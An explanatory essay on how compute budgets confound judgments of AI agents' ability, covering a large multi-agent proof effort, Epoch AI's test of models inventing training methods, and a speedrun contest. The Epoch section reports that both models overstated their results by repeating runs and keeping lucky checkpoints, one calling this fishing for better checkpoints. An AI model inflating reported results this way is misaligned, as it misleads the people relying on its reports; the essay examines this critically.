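A model's owner can also spend a large budget by running many copies of it. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and that OpenAI published the solution in September 2026. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof.

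Together the agents worked for

10,000 × 88 hours = 880,000 hours,

or about 100 years of one agent's time. A single agent would not necessarily have found the proof in a century, because it would have had to keep track of a hundred years of work. Nor does the number show that the problem needed 10,000 agents. A hundred of them might have managed in a few months, or in the same 88 hours.

The result is also weak evidence of how good each agent was. Suppose the agents had worked separately and a checker had picked out any correct proof. If each agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded. At 1 in 10,000, the team would have succeeded 63% of the time, and at 1 in 100,000, about 10% of the time. One success is therefore compatible with individual chances that differ by a factor of 100. Each agent's ability is even harder to estimate if the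 agents divided up the work and shared results.

It is also unclear how much knowledge the agents started with. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If a person supplied the main idea, the agents had less to discover than the scale of their search suggests.

A month later, Epoch AI published a much less impressive result from a much smaller budget. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on a graphics chip and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper describing that method or had internet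 access.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and at similar training times it achieved only 15%. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods instead of inventing one. Fable's method brought no improvement.

Both models had reported better results than these. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best ones, so luck made a useless method look good. Fable described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If luck typically moves a score up or down by one point, the best of ten identical runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points. A larger budget allows more runs, so it can raise the reported score without improving the method.

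A lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the failure. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had apparently been exposed to the human method in training, but still fell short of its results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. However, knowing an idea is different from knowing how to make it work, and researchers often learn much of the latter from experience they don't describe in the paper.

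An agent may do badly partly because it uses its budget poorly. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises a Princeton project in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to investigate research questions. They managed the engineering but not the research, and one cause was that they gave too little attention to the resources they had left. An agent that managed the same budget better might have got further.

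The mathematicians' problem also suits a large team better. A computer can check a proof with little computation, so thousands of agents can try different ideas and discard the failures. But an agent testing a training method has to train a model, wait for the result, and repeat the run to rule out luck. Giving each of 10,000 agents as many chip-hours as Epoch gave each model would take 30 million chip-hours. Adding copies that can think but can't run experiments might help little, like speeding up Hutter's agent but not its environment.

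Neither case separates the quality of the models from the resources they used. We don't know how well one company's agents would have done on the proof with less than their enormous budget, or whether the two models in Epoch's test would have done better with ten times their small one. The tasks and the models also differed, so the two results don't lie on the same performance curve. Epoch's comparison with people is also incomplete, because it chose a human method that was known to work. Other researchers may have spent as much on ideas that failed, and a fair comparison would include those attempts.

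Giving two models the same hardware and task compares them better, although it still doesn't equalise their knowledge. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports on a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, in which 18 models had the same eight chips but not the same running time. Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and the target in 8.7 days, while Sol closed 35.9% in 6.1 days. Prime Intellect found that the models differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None invented a fundamentally new method, and the best entries relied on ideas similar to published ones.

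This reverses the order in Epoch's test, where Sol did better than Fable. The two models may have different strengths, since the contest rewarded combining known ideas, while Epoch asked for a new one. But Sol's small gain in Epoch's test also seems to have come from known methods, and with only a few runs and a large element of luck, either model could have come out ahead.
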